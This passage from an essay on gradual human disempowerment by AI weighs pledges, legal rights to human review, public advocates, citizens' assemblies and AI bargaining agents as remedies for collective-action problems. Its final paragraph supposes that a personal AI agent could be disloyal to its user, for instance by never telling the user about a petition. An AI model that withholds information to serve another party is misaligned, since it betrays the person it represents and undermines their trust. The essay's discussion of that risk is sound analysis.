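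Pledges may work better in small communities. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, and the promise takes effect once ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed. Ten may be enough because children compare themselves mainly with their classmates. Parents who dislike AI but fear that their child will fall behind could make a similar pledge. However, a family that breaks the promise faces no penalty beyond the other families' disapproval.

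The National Popular Vote compact shows how a national pledge can stall. Since 2007, some American states have agreed to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate with the most votes nationwide. The agreement binds them only once its members hold 270 electoral votes, enough to elect the president. By 2024 they had 209. The most willing states had joined, and many of the rest were run by politicians who thought the change would hurt their party.

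### Rights to sue or to see a human

Few people would sue an insurer over a one-dollar loss. But suppose a law entitled policyholders to $1,000 each if the insurer refused their claims without human review, and let them sue together. A lawyer who represented a thousand of them for 30% of the award could earn $300,000. The law would give lawyers a concentrated benefit for challenging a diffuse cost, and policyholders wouldn't need to organize beforehand.

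An Illinois law on biometric data has worked this way. People can sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and can recover at least $1,000 per violation. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one case. But companies facing large claims have a strong reason to lobby against the law, and in 2024 the state limited how much each person could recover.

Other laws give people a right to human involvement. Under European data protection law, someone seriously affected by a fully automated decision can usually demand that a person step in. An employer or insurer can defeat the purpose by having someone approve the software's answers without reading them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refused payments. Cigna disputed the report.

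Even a genuine right to a human decision may preserve few human roles if most people prefer a fast answer. Suppose the benefits agency that replaced a thousand officials lets any claimant ask for a human decision, and 2% do. It might then keep 20 officials in addition to its ten managers. On the earlier assumption about refusals, the chance that at least one of these 30 people would resist an unlawful order is 26%, compared with 9.6% for the managers alone and near certainty for a thousand officials. Claimants would have a remedy for bad decisions in their own cases, but the public would lose most of its protection against unlawful orders.

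### Public advocates and citizens' assemblies

A government can also pay someone to represent people who won't organize. Most American states fund an office that speaks for households when electric companies ask to raise their rates. No family would hire an expert to contest an increase of $2 a month, but the office can do it for all of them. Such offices weaken the premises that scattered losers go unrepresented and that industry shapes the rules, because taxes pay for the opposition.

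Publicly funded legal services fought Australia's Robodebt scheme for years, which shows that such advocates can persist when their clients are poor and scattered, but also that they can be slow to win. The government they oppose may control their budget, and somebody must first persuade legislators to create an advocate's office. An advocate for collective human influence would also need specific duties, such as challenging an agency's plan to dismiss officials without a way to bring them back.

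In a citizens' assembly, a government invites randomly chosen people to study a question and recommend an answer. Members have more reason than ordinary voters to study the question, because each has much more influence. If 99 members were each as likely to vote yes as no, each would have about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote. In an equally balanced electorate of 100 million, the chance would be about one in 12,500. Companies also can't build relationships with members before they are chosen, since nobody knows who they will be.

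Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018 recommended allowing abortion, and two thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum. In British Columbia, an assembly proposed a new voting system in 2004. Almost 58% of voters supported it the next year, but the government had required 60%, so it failed. An assembly's organizers choose the question and the experts, and a government can ignore the recommendations. An assembly on AI might hear a great deal about dangerous models and never discuss the use of AI in welfare offices.

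### AI as an organizing tool

AI could make it much easier to find people with the same complaint and draft a detailed submission to a regulator. In a program thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Obadia (2026) envisions AI agents that easily mobilize people and negotiate for them.

Lower costs would not remove free riding. If AI cut the cost of the hypothetical $100 million campaign to $10 million, a $20 gift would still return only two hundredths of a cent to the giver, up from two thousandths. It would take ten donors of $1 million to fund the campaign instead of a hundred, which would help considerably. But the firms could use AI too. If it made their lobbying ten times more effective, the firm that saved $10 for each dollar it spent would save $100.

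The public might gain more from the reduction in effort, since an AI agent could make writing a detailed comment on a proposed rule as easy as signing a petition. But officials may come to give AI-written comments as little weight as they give form letters.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts by private agreement if bargaining were cheap enough. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes, more ambitiously, that AI agents could make it that cheap. Its author, Seb Krier, leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting the extra pollution.

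Krier also describes a "bargaining club" for homeowners facing a new development. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the answers into one offer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone gets the same price and an inflated figure could prevent a deal, but an owner can sometimes gain. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. If all must agree, the common price has to be at least $30,000. The third owner could claim to need $40,000 and would get it if the developer could afford to pay all three that much.

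Bargaining also requires people to have something to sell. Residents can charge for pollution if the law gives them a right to clean air, and Krier accepts that governments must decide who starts with which rights. No law gives anyone a share of collective human influence, and if one did, people might sell it cheaply. If a million policyholders would each give up human review for $5, an insurer could buy them all out for $5 million. Krier would settle some community questions by equal votes instead of money, which could prevent this if the votes covered AI delegation.

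Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, considers a world where everyone has an AI system that faithfully represents them. He thinks this would help somewhat but would not be enough, because companies and states would have AI representatives too. Companies today have to rely on human thinking, so a clever person can sometimes outwit them. In Kulveit's scenario, that person's cheap model would face the most powerful model the company could buy.

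Even if everyone had equally capable models, a company's systems would still coordinate more easily than those of separate individuals. Kulveit concludes that people would also need institutions, something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

Krier is more optimistic about inequality. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and expects AI agents to become similarly cheap. Until then, governments could give people "agent vouchers," much as they pay for public defenders. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute site, which published the essay, objects that the rich would still have better agents. The comparison with phones is weak here, because AI can often solve harder problems when its owner pays for more computing.

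The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests another reason for optimism, which is that people would see a gradual problem coming and have strong incentives to fix it, with AI to help them. Better advice from AI would help people who had failed to notice a loss. It would help less with free riding, since an honest adviser would tell a selfish person that their $20 gift was a bad investment. Personal agents could overcome this only by making binding agreements with one another, and those would face the same problems as other conditional pledges.

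People who let AI agents handle their politics would also delegate some of the influence they wanted to protect. The agent might come from a company their campaign was trying to restrain. Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents, but users would first have to notice the disloyalty, which might mean realizing that their agent never told them about a petition.
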